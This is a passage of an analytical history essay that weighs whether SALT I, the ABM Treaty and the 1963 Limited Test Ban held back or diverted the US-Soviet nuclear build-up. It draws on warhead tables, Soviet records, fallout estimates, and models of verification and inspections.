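| | US missile warheads | US strategic total | Soviet missile warheads | Soviet strategic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,900 | 5,239 | 1,648 | 2,216 |
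| 1972 | 4,028 | 7,873 | 2,005 | 2,573 |
| 1980 | 7,040 | 10,608 | 6,912 | 7,480 |
| 1986 | 7,797 | 12,386 | 9,308 | 10,108 |
| 1987 | 7,932 | 13,173 | 9,582 | 10,442 |

The two countries' combined strategic total more than doubled between 1972 and 1986, from about 10,400 to about 22,500. The American total peaked in 1987. The Soviet total kept rising until 1989, when it reached about 11,500 according to the 1997 edition.

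The numbers are estimates, especially on the Soviet side. They assume that every Soviet MIRVed missile carried as many warheads as it could or as later treaties assumed, which Norris and Cochran think unlikely. The Pentagon's published figures are lower throughout, with 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet warheads in January 1980. Part of the gap comes from the number of bombs assigned to American aircraft, which the Pentagon preferred not to reveal. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) says the estimates have "considerable uncertainties" but are good enough for broad comparisons. Both series show American warheads increasing rapidly in the early 1970s and Soviet warheads in the late 1970s.

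The total American stockpile also included battlefield weapons and warheads in storage, which SALT I did not cover. It peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to declassified figures in Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010). Over the next twenty years it shrank, while the number of strategic warheads in it more than doubled. The decline began five years before SALT I, so the smaller stockpile is not evidence that the agreement worked.

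The United States added warheads without adding explosive power. The National Academy of Sciences notes that the combined yield of American weapons fell steadily from the mid-1960s. The average yield per weapon fell from over a megaton to just above 200 kilotons by the 1990s, which fits the shift to small, accurate warheads.

### The "permitted channels"

Gerard Smith had predicted the move to warheads almost three years before SALT I. He told a committee chaired by Kissinger that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and that the negotiators might fool themselves that they had accomplished something. Kieninger's main text dates this warning to June 1969, but a footnote dates it to 17 July and places it at a meeting of the National Security Council. The State Department's published *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* confirms the July date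 but shows that Smith was speaking to the Review Group, a lower-level committee. Kieninger may have confused the two occasions because Smith had made a similar argument to the same committee on 19 June, when he said that without limits on technology the arms race could continue "and even be more expensive".

Smith also thought a narrow agreement was a poor bargain, because it would recognize the Soviet Union as an equal and the United States ought to get more in return than a freeze on land-based missiles. He thought limiting more weapons would also make cheating easier to spot, since any new activity would be suspicious. Later in the July meeting, Smith remarked that some observers thought the United States was doing more nuclear testing under the limited test ban than before it.

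The Joint Chiefs disagreed with the whole approach. Their representative had said in June that controlling technology through a MIRV ban was neither feasible nor desirable. Kissinger ended the July discussion by setting out both positions, including the argument that a limited agreement "would shift the arms race into the permitted areas". The White House had therefore heard and understood the warning before the talks opened in November.

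In June 1972 Kissinger presented the same effect to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as an advantage. The Interim Agreement, he said, "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant lead. Kieninger argues that Nixon knew the old numerical lead was gone and wanted a lead in quality to replace it. In March 1972 Nixon recalled that the United States had had "a ten to one superiority" at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. (Norris and Cochran's figures for 1962 suggest about seven to one in strategic warheads.) If Kieninger is right, Nixon's memory of the crisis made him keener to keep MIRVs.

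Kieninger calls this policy the "MIRV mistake" because Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would follow. But Kissinger correctly predicted that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement. At the end of 1977, the United States had about 10,800 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had about 4,200.

But by the same date the Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in land-based missile warheads. It took the lead in all missile warheads in 1981, but did not lead in total strategic warheads at any point in the 1980s. Kieninger cites American intelligence forecasts of up to 14,000 Soviet land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number that Norris and Cochran later counted.

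### Whether SALT I encouraged MIRVs

The American MIRV programme was years old when the talks began. A 1973 book that Krepon quotes dates the idea of a MIRVed Minuteman to 1962 or 1963. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, and the first flight test was in August 1968. According to Kieninger, the United States had made seven MIRV test flights of Minuteman by June 1969, five months before the talks opened, and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. Both Minuteman III and Poseidon were in service well before Nixon signed SALT I, so the agreement cannot have caused the United States to develop MIRVs or begin deploying them.

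SALT I could still have caused the United States to deploy multiple-warhead missiles faster, but the yearly figures show little sign of a lasting acceleration after May 1972. The Air Force appears to have installed about 100 Minuteman III missiles a year from 1970 to 1973, 50 in 1974 and 100 in 1975. The Navy appears to have put Poseidon on seven submarines in 1971, five in 1972 and eight in 1973, then on only eleven more over the next five years.

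The talks might have helped the MIRV programme before there was any agreement, by making MIRVs useful for bargaining. John Foster, the former Livermore director who now ran Pentagon research, told Congress that MIRVs would "help the US position in the SALT talks". He also suggested that the United States could negotiate over them if the Soviet Union did not defend its cities against missiles. Smith did not find them helpful in the negotiations. Foster was also defending an existing programme, which officials had other reasons for wanting.

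The most important of those reasons was the number of targets. At the June 1969 meeting, Nixon asked why MIRVs were important and whether the reason was to hit additional targets. Wheeler answered "Targets". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told senators the same year that MIRVs were a response to dispersed, vulnerable targets and that clusters of unaimed warheads were the answer to missile defence.

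If the main purpose of MIRVs was to get past Soviet defences, deployment should have slowed once the ABM Treaty limited those defences. In March 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate committee that the United States did not need MIRVs, and would not deploy them, without a Soviet missile defence. By then the United States had about 400 Minuteman III and 320 Poseidon missiles in service. Schlesinger said that research on MIRVs guarded against the Soviet Union breaking the treaty, but this does not explain deployment on that scale. The demand to cover more targets, which did not depend on SALT I, explains it better.

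Kieninger also argues that the Interim Agreement forced the Nixon administration to put more resources into strategic weapons. The politics of the agreement offer some support for this. According to the Defense Department's history, the Joint Chiefs supported the SALT process on condition that research and development of new strategic weapons continued. Like the Chiefs' safeguards of 1963, this condition made weapons programmes harder to cut. But the condition is better evidence that SALT I protected later American weapons than that it produced the MIRVs of the early 1970s.

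According to the same history, arms racing "was in fact exacerbated" because the agreements set no limit on MIRV technology and expressly allowed modernisation. This claim covers SALT I and the 1979 SALT II treaty together. It also does not distinguish what the agreements permitted from what they caused. A country that modernises its missiles under an agreement might have done the same without one.

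American MIRVs may have done more than SALT I to encourage Soviet ones. The State Department and McNamara warned in the 1960s that an American programme would push the Soviet Union into building its own. Senator Henry Jackson's subcommittee took the opposite view in 1968, arguing that if the United States could build MIRVs, prudence required assuming that the Soviet Union could too. Either way, Soviet designers must have been at work before SALT I. Smith's agency predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. In October 1972, a CIA official told colleagues that the agency had confirmed the existence of a big new Soviet missile. Engineers could not have got that far if they had started after the agreement, which was signed less than five months earlier.

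The freeze probably had more influence on how many of these missiles the Soviet Union fitted with MIRVs. The ban on new silos did not constrain the United States, which had already stopped adding launchers. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. After May 1972, it could add warheads on land only by putting several on each missile. Soviet missiles were well suited to this because they could lift much heavier loads than American ones. Jackson warned in 1972 that the Soviet Union started with 50 per cent more launchers and 400 per cent more throw weight (the load its missiles could carry), and could turn both into a lead in warheads.

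This is the best argument that SALT I diverted the arms race as well as failing to stop it. But even without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have built the MIRVs and put some of them in new silos. If so, the freeze changed the form of the Soviet build-up but also made it smaller.

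## The case that the agreements held back a larger build-up

Officials who defended SALT I in 1972 admitted that it did not limit warheads and allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but argued that the Soviet Union would have built far more missiles without it. According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to Kissinger's office, supporters should compare the agreement "not with an ideal agreement but with the situation we would face" if there were none.

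On this account, Soviet factories were in full production. The United States planned no more land-based missiles and could not have a new type of missile submarine before 1978, so for years it could not match the Soviet numbers. The agreement did not restrict its only active offensive programme, MIRVs. The agreement therefore stopped part of the Soviet build-up without requiring the United States to give up any of its own plans.

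Defenders of the test ban similarly argue that without it, more people would have died from fallout and more countries would have the bomb.

### Depth of cooperation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, define the depth of cooperation as the gap between what states do under an agreement and what they would have done without it. They argue that a good record of compliance may show only that the treaties require little, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They were answering scholars who had noticed that governments usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes cheating, and had concluded that punishment matters little. In their model of a tariff agreement, larger cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the treaty, so deeper agreements need harsher punishments.

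Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest approximating it roughly, using either the situation when the treaty was signed or a projection of the yearly change before it. They judge that the Interim Agreement had little depth, because it froze land-based launchers at existing levels and let the Soviet Union finish the silos it was building.

Projecting the yearly change forward gives a very different answer. The Soviet Union added about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks. At that rate it would have added 1,000 more over the five years of the agreement, reaching about 2,600 land-based launchers by 1977 instead of the permitted 1,618. By this measure, the freeze would have lowered the total by 38 per cent. The 1991 START treaty, which Downs and colleagues count as a deeper agreement, cut missile launchers and bombers by about 30 per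 cent.

Both methods give zero for the American side. According to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), the United States already had exactly as many launchers in 1969 as the 1972 agreement recorded. Kissinger later wrote in a Time magazine essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that the totals matched the force the Pentagon had chosen "long before there was any thought of arms control". He was answering critics who thought the United States had conceded too much, but his remark also means that the agreement did not take away any launchers the Pentagon wanted. The case for the freeze therefore depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without it.

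### How many silos the freeze prevented

The figure of 1,000 extra missiles came up in the Senate hearings of 1972. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, was suspicious of it. In his testimony, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972), he called it a "curious reversal" of earlier official forecasts, which had regularly predicted that Soviet construction would level off. The last two annual defence reports had described silo building as coming to a stop, and the Secretary of Defense had said that year that improvements to existing Soviet forces worried him most.

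Van Cleave opposed the agreement, so he had a motive for playing down what it prevented. The forecasts he cited also had a poor record. *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a CIA history, reports that American estimates in the 1960s tended to put future Soviet forces too low. An official in 1972 could reasonably have distrusted another prediction that the build-up was about to end.

Soviet records that came to light after the Cold War are better evidence than either side's forecasts. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. They include yearly counts of land-based missiles by model, leaving out the oldest types:

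| | Land-based missiles | Models introduced after 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,254 | 0 |
| 1971 | 1,308 | 0 |
| 1972 | 1,293 | 0 |
| 1974 | 1,166 | 210 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 770 |
| 1978 | 1,416 | 1,026 |

The Soviet build-up had almost stopped before Nixon went to Moscow. The total rose by only 54 between 1970 and 1971. Including the 209 older missiles that American intelligence counted separately, the Soviet Union already had about 1,460 missiles on land in 1970. The average increase of 200 a year during the talks therefore combines rapid growth at the beginning with very slow growth later.

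The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), a secret estimate finished that October, also concluded that the large deployment programmes of the 1960s had "run their course". The freeze had been agreed five months earlier, so the CIA knew that the Soviet Union could not start new silos. But it also reported that deployment of the SS-9, the heaviest Soviet missile, had stopped in 1970, before the freeze.

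The defenders' best evidence is that the Soviet Union was still building silos. The CIA counted 1,527 launchers in service and another 91 under construction, which together make the agreement's figure of 1,618. The Soviet government would not have been building 91 more if it already had all the silos it wanted. Most of the 91 were small silos at two complexes whose missiles may have been meant for Europe, but they were still an expansion.

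Officials said they had interrupted the momentum of the Soviet programme. The table shows that between 1972 and 1978 the Soviet Union installed just over 1,000 missiles of new or upgraded models, about as many as in the alarming projection. But they mostly replaced older missiles, and the total rose by only 123. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) argues that the agreement had not slowed the Soviet programme at all, because the first of four new missiles appeared in 1974. This is right about the pace of production, but the freeze may still have turned an expansion into a replacement programme.

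The dates suggest that the Soviet Union had planned to replace its missiles anyway. According to Podvig, work on all three MIRVed missiles of the 1970s began in 1969 or 1970, and engineers designed two of them to fit modified existing silos. At the 1972 hearing, Van Cleave and Senator Jackson agreed that replacing the SS-9 and the smaller SS-11 could take up almost all the capacity the Soviet missile industry had ever shown. The industry could hardly have built 1,000 additional missiles at the same time.

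In an internal debate in the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners also settled on a target of 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s, and they meant to stay at that level. Kataev's counts for 1984 come to about 6,000 warheads, or 6,450 if each warhead in a cluster is counted separately, which is close to the target. Podvig concludes that internal factors, chiefly the cost of converting silos, limited the programme, and "not necessarily" arms control. The only clear success he credits to arms control is the 1979 SALT II treaty's limit on warheads per missile, and he has doubts even about that.

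But the planners were working during the talks and may have chosen a target they expected an agreement to allow. Excluding the 209 older launchers, the ceiling on land-based launchers was 1,409. The Soviet force stood at 1,416 in the late 1970s and at almost exactly 1,398 throughout the 1980s. It would have levelled off like this whether the limit held the Soviet Union back or merely matched its existing plans.

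The number of silos the freeze prevented is probably much closer to zero than to 1,000. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 54 missiles a year, as it did between 1970 and 1971, it would have built about 270 more in five years, which is a reasonable upper estimate.

"Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers", Kissinger's staff wrote, but now they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement. On this view the freeze was insurance against a Soviet build-up, valuable even if none had been coming. That insurance had some value to a government that had repeatedly misjudged the size of the Soviet force. Nixon suggested that without the agreements the United States would have had to spend an extra $15 billion a year. Van Cleave replied that he could not see how the agreements had reduced the Soviet threat by anything like that much.

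### Submarines

The limit on submarines probably restrained the Soviet Union more than the limit on silos did, because its shipyards were still launching about eight missile submarines a year. Kissinger's office expected 80 to 85 modern boats by 1977 without an agreement. Van Cleave extended the Pentagon's earlier forecasts and got 66 to 69, only slightly more than the 62 the agreement allowed. At 12 to 16 missiles per boat, his figures imply the ceiling prevented roughly 50 to 110 additional launchers.

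The Soviet Union's later behaviour suggests that the ceiling of 62 missile submarines mattered. From the late 1970s it stayed within the ceiling by withdrawing older submarines as new ones entered service. The withdrawn submarines were only about ten years old, so the navy had less reason to retire them without the ceiling, though it might still have retired some if it did not want more than 62.

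The Soviet Union could exchange old launchers for new submarine missiles. These launchers included 209 on land, most of them without protective silos. Kissinger's staff noted that such missiles were most useful for striking first, since they were unlikely to survive an attack. Replacing them with missiles hidden at sea made a surprise attack slightly less attractive to both sides, though the Soviet Union would have scrapped the old launchers eventually.

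### What the ABM Treaty stopped

The ABM Treaty might have held back offensive missiles as well as defences. Suppose a country expects an enemy's first strike to destroy half its warheads, and wants 200 of the rest to reach their targets. If the enemy has no missile defence, the country needs 400 warheads. Now suppose the enemy deploys 300 interceptors, each with a two in three chance of stopping a warhead. They would stop about 200, so 400 warheads must survive the first strike and the country needs 800 in all. Cautious planners who assume that every interceptor works will want 1,000. The enemy then faces a much larger force and has a reason to add interceptors and missiles of its own.

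American and Soviet behaviour in the 1960s gives this argument some support. The CIA's 1972 estimate suggested that Soviet designers had put clusters of warheads on the SS-9 and SS-11 to get through a nationwide American missile defence. When the designers made that decision, the United States had only proposed the defence, and it never built it. Two agencies that took part in the estimate, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence, thought it exaggerated American influence on Soviet plans. Britain later spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to get the warheads of its few submarine missiles past the interceptors around Moscow.

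The treaty's critics object that the defences worked too poorly to matter. An attacker could overwhelm them with MIRVs or decoys, or blind their radars with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. But a weak defence can still drive an arms race if the other side's planners fear that it may work or improve. Kissinger's staff considered limits on Soviet defences "critically important", as vital to American retaliation as protecting the missiles before launch, so they cannot have been sure that the Soviet interceptors were useless.

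The objection that Congress was already turning against missile defence is harder to answer. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and Kissinger wanted their system, Safeguard, to protect missile silos and to stop small or accidental attacks, and Congress at first funded sites only in North Dakota and Montana. Kissinger's staff admitted in 1972 that they "could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances". Even a four-site version had support mainly as a bargaining chip. The United States never built the Washington site that the treaty allowed. The North Dakota site became fully operational in 1975, and the government shut it down within months.

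The treaty prevented the Montana site and perhaps one or two others in the United States. Its effect on the Soviet Union is less certain. Kissinger's staff feared a nationwide Soviet system, but the Soviet Union defended only Moscow and never used its right to a second site. Neither country built as much as the treaty allowed, which suggests that cost and poor technology limited them in the 1970s at least as much as the treaty did.

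The treaty mattered more in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan wanted defences based in space and Congress used the treaty's terms to restrict their testing. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty's rules on where such radars could be located. After years of American complaints, the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

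The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from deploying weapons designed to penetrate defences, just as it did not stop the United States from deploying MIRVs. Kataev's counts show no SS-11s with clusters of three warheads before 1975, and 340 in 1976. If Soviet designers developed these missiles to get past an American defence, the military deployed them after the treaty had removed that reason. Podvig suggests that the MIRVed missiles deployed in the same years had a different purpose, which was to leave the Soviet Union enough warheads to retaliate after an American attack.

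Van Cleave thought the treaty increased the danger of war. A defence of missile silos, unlike a defence of cities, helps a country keep its ability to retaliate, so it gives the other side no reason to strike first. He argued that the United States had given up most of this protection while accepting a larger Soviet force that threatened its silos. His logic is sound, but the threat was smaller than he feared. Podvig found that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically miss by 350 to 430 metres, whereas American intelligence had estimated 220 to 280. By 1991, he calculated, the Soviet Union had only barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

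The end of the treaty offers a partial test. After withdrawing in 2002, the United States deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons, including a manoeuvring glider that carries nuclear warheads and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defences. Yet the number of strategic warheads the two countries deployed fell over the same period. The withdrawal seems to have encouraged new kinds of Russian weapon without starting a race to deploy more warheads, perhaps because 44 interceptors could stop only a small part of the Russian force.

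### Fallout after 1963

The benefit to health is easier to establish than any effect on missiles. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, in *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2000), estimated that all atmospheric tests had a total yield of about 440 megatons. The United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about 400 of these, all before the treaty, and both then stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China accounted for about 31, nearly all after the treaty.

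The committee estimated that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts, a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on health, in 1963. It fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century, a drop of around 95 per cent. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so fallout added only about 5 per cent to that even at its peak. People who lived downwind of a test site or drank a lot of fresh milk received much higher doses from fallout.

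Some radioactive substances from the tests declined faster than others. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, loses half its radioactivity in eight days, so the danger from it passed within months of a test. Strontium-90, which collects in bones and teeth, takes about 29 years to lose half. By the mid-1960s, tests had almost doubled the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. That amount then fell steadily, mostly because oceans and plants absorbed the carbon-14. Some underground tests leaked, as the American test Baneberry did in December 1970, but they released far less radioactivity than explosions in the open air.

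Estimates of deaths depend heavily on the method. Researchers usually multiply the radiation dose that people received by a risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose, which comes largely from studies of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so a very small dose to billions of people still produces many estimated deaths. Radiation agencies generally use this assumption, but the effects at such low doses are too small to observe directly.

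In 1993 the UN committee estimated that the world's population would receive a total dose of about 7 million person-sieverts by 2200. At the common estimate of one fatal cancer for every 20 person-sieverts, this comes to about 350,000 deaths. The committee's figure for all future time was about 30 million person-sieverts, mostly from carbon-14 over thousands of years, which would mean 1.5 million deaths. The American study that estimated 11,000 deaths in the United States used the same kind of calculation.

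In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2017), the economist Keith Meyers used official death records and yearly estimates of fallout from the Nevada tests in each American county to compare how death rates changed in counties that received more fallout and counties that received less. Much of the exposure came through milk, because cows ate contaminated grass, and many of the worst affected counties were far from Nevada. Meyers estimated that the fallout caused at least 340,000 additional American deaths between 1951 and 1973.

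This is about 30 times the American health agencies' figure, although it covers fewer tests. Meyers's method can detect deaths that cancer calculations leave out, since it includes every cause. But it is reliable only if nothing else that raised death rates followed the same pattern as fallout. That may not be true, because rain, for example, brings down fallout and also affects farm incomes. The dose calculations are probably the safer guide, but Meyers's result is a reason to suspect that they are too low.

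The treaty saved lives only to the extent that it prevented tests. The UN committee's figures imply roughly 800 deaths by 2200 for each megaton exploded in the air. The superpowers averaged about 22 megatons a year up to 1962, so each further year at that rate might have caused about 18,000 deaths worldwide. This is a crude estimate, because fallout also depends on the weapon's design and the height of the explosion. Without a treaty, public anger might still have reduced atmospheric testing, but both governments would probably have returned to it, as they had in 1961 and 1962 after almost three years without tests.

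### Whether the test ban slowed new nuclear states

Kennedy hoped that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 100 countries signed it within months, and each gave up tests in the atmosphere, which are cheaper than tests underground. Testing underground requires deep shafts, special instruments and some confidence that the explosion will stay contained. A country that could not afford underground tests, or did not know how to carry them out, might delay its bomb or never build one.

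The treaty doesn't seem to have slowed China or France, which had refused to sign it. China exploded its first bomb on a tower in October 1964 and dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft less than three years later. France tested in the air over the Pacific until 1974, and China continued atmospheric testing until 1980.

India did sign the treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device at the bottom of a shaft about 100 metres deep in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful experiment. The test did not break the treaty because it was underground. India had already built a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, which are much harder to build than a shaft, so having to test underground was probably a minor obstacle. Pakistan, which had also signed, tested underground in 1998.

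A country can also build a simple bomb without a full test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Israel and South Africa joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and neither has acknowledged a test. South Africa drilled two test shafts in the Kalahari desert in the 1970s but finished its six bombs without using the shafts. For all these countries, the main difficulty was obtaining enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the test ban did not restrict.

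The treaty may have been a greater obstacle to hydrogen bombs. China and France both tested megaton weapons in the open air within about eight years of their first explosions. India said it had tested a hydrogen bomb underground in 1998, but many foreign seismologists thought the explosion was too small for the bomb to have fully worked. A new nuclear state that can't test at high yields may find it harder to perfect a hydrogen bomb. But India had carried out far fewer tests than China or France, so the restriction to underground testing may not explain the apparent shortfall.

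By the mid-1970s seven countries had built or exploded a nuclear device, including Israel, which has never admitted it. Kennedy had feared there would be 15 to 25. American security guarantees to West Germany and Japan probably explain more of the difference than the test ban does, and so does the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The test ban may have helped by making it more embarrassing for a government that had publicly renounced atmospheric tests to start a weapons programme. West Germany signed the ban within two weeks of the superpowers, which gave Soviet leaders the assurance they had most wanted, but it had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

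## Whether leaders wanted deeper limits and could have verified them

The test ban left out underground explosions and SALT I left out warheads, although negotiators discussed limits on both. One explanation is that neither government could check the other's compliance without inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not admit enough of them. Another is that leaders did not want deeper limits, because they were using the agreements to compete or to settle other quarrels. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar distinction between verification and willingness in arms control today, and adds that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter.

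The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban in 1963 and on a MIRV ban in 1970. If verification was the obstacle, there should be evidence that leaders tried to solve the problem and failed. If leaders did not want deeper limits, there should be evidence that they passed up limits they could have verified.

### The monitoring trade-off

The two agreements limited activities that were easy to detect from outside. American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. Digging a missile silo takes months, and satellites can photograph the work. Small underground tests and the number of warheads on each missile, which the agreements did not limit, were harder to check. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and American scientists calculated that setting it off in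 a huge underground cavity could weaken the signal a hundredfold or more. Satellites cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone.

Inspectors could have closed these gaps, but governments refused to admit them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a country can always prove it is keeping an agreement by letting its rival look everywhere, but the rival then learns other things as well. Inspectors who search an air base for banned missiles may also find out where its radars are and how many of its aircraft can fly, which would help the rival attack it.

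Suppose one country must visit ten of its rival's bases a year to be confident of catching a violation, but the rival thinks that more than six visits would make an attack tempting. No number of visits satisfies both, so they make no agreement, even though both would gain from one. If satellites do enough of the monitoring that four visits are sufficient, both countries can accept any number from four to six. If satellites can do all the monitoring, they need no inspectors.

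How much monitoring is enough depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country that arms in secret pays a cost *k* and has a chance λ of finishing its new weapons in a given period. If it does not finish, its rival has a chance τ of noticing the attempt. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, an agreement without inspectors is possible when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

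S is the two countries' combined savings from the agreement, and G is how much better off the cheating country is with the new weapons than if it is caught and punished. The left side is the most the cheating country can expect to lose, since the agreement ends whether it succeeds or is caught. The right side is its expected gain. If S is 10, λ is 0.1, *k* is 1 and G is 40, the rival must notice at least 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If G is 80, it must notice at least 67 per cent.

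An agreement's inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping to the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off explains which weapons the superpowers limited. The American freeze proposal of 1964 would have sent inspectors into missile factories. The Soviet Union refused, but American officials also had doubts, because inspections might have revealed secrets about American warheads. SALT I used no inspectors and limited launchers, which satellites could see. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspectors. The United States first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same access at home. Negotiators settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned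 missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

The comparison between the 1964 freeze talks and SALT I is weaker evidence for the importance of satellites than it seems. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman date SALT I to 1979 and credit it to satellites launched since the freeze talks. But Nixon signed it in 1972, and American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s. Better satellites may still have helped, but Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a note that another reason the Soviet Union refused in 1964 was that it was behind.

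Verification also cannot explain why the test ban came in 1963, since the treaty would have been about as easy to verify two years earlier. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban atmospheric tests and rely on each country's own instruments, and Khrushchev refused. That November the Soviet Union proposed banning tests in the air, in space and under water, with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests and no inspectors, and the United States and Britain refused. The limits of monitoring narrowed the choice of treaties, but agreement also depended on whether leaders wanted one.

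### Agreements as a way to compete

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer distinguishes three goals governments have for arms control. Disarmament means fewer weapons and less power for the people and institutions that promote them. Stability means limits on weapons that reward striking first. Advantage means limits that fall harder on the rival, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to 60 percent of their naval strength between the world wars.

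Maurer points out that seeking an advantage through arms control can also help prevent war. If one country is more likely than others to start a war, keeping it weaker makes war less likely. Maurer also thinks the most successful agreements have drawn support from people with different aims.

Maurer (2022) argues in *Competitive arms control* that Nixon, Kissinger and Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, used the SALT talks to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was ahead. They also had to accommodate officials who wanted cooperation, and to give Congress a coherent reason for the policy. If Maurer is right, the White House left warheads out of SALT I on purpose.

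Coe and Vaynman reply that even leaders who want superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If both sides could agree on the balance of forces that an arms race would produce, they could adopt that balance at once and save the cost of the race. The argument is right in principle, but such an agreement works only if both sides expect roughly the same result. If each expects to do well in the race, no agreement will look better to both than racing.

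The test ban may have served a different purpose. Like Cameron, the historian Marc Trachtenberg connects it with the quarrel over Germany. His *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats it as part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany non-nuclear and West Berlin secure. A treaty that West Germany signed could support that settlement even if it allowed underground tests. If the German question mattered most, neither leader had much reason to make large concessions for a comprehensive ban.

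Some of the evidence in Burr and Montford's collection fits this reading. Kennedy allowed his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to use the multilateral force in bargaining. This plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet alarmed Soviet leaders because West Germany would take part. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, complained bitterly that Washington had not consulted him about the treaty. But when Khrushchev asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, the American and British negotiators put him off. Any settlement over Germany was therefore mostly unspoken and is hard to prove. This reading also explains why a limited ban was enough for both leaders better than it explains why they had spent months arguing over a comprehensive one.

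### Seven inspections or three

That argument was mainly about how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors. In 1961 the United States wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer later that year. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors there, which implies about 100 such tremors a year.

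After American underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small earthquakes were more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva experts had thought, and that a ban would therefore need more inspections. Soviet negotiators disputed the new numbers, and they were right. The work was so secret that American scientists took several years to find the mistake. By the summer of 1962, a research programme called Project Vela had shown that there were fewer tremors that could be mistaken for tests than the United States had estimated.

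This mattered as much as the number of inspections. Suppose a country hides five tests among a year's unidentified events, and inspectors pick events at random and recognise any test site they visit. Their chance of catching at least one test would be:

| Inspections a year | 100 unidentified events | 40 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 34% |
| 5 | 23% | 51% |
| 7 | 31% | 64% |
| 20 | 68% | 98% |

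Three inspections among 40 unexplained events would be slightly more likely to catch a violation than seven among 100. By reducing the number of unexplained events, better seismometers could therefore have closed much of the gap between the two governments without either changing its offer. Real inspectors would have done better than random selection, because information from spies and satellites could have helped them choose where to look.

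The final dispute began with a misunderstanding. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy at the end of 1962 to accept two or three inspections a year. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. So Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, but the official American position was still eight to ten.

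Kennedy came down to seven inspections a year. He had authorised William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not discuss any number above three. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". According to the National Academies, some participants saw five as the logical compromise, but neither leader apparently felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy worried about the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that offering three had used up his credit with his colleagues.

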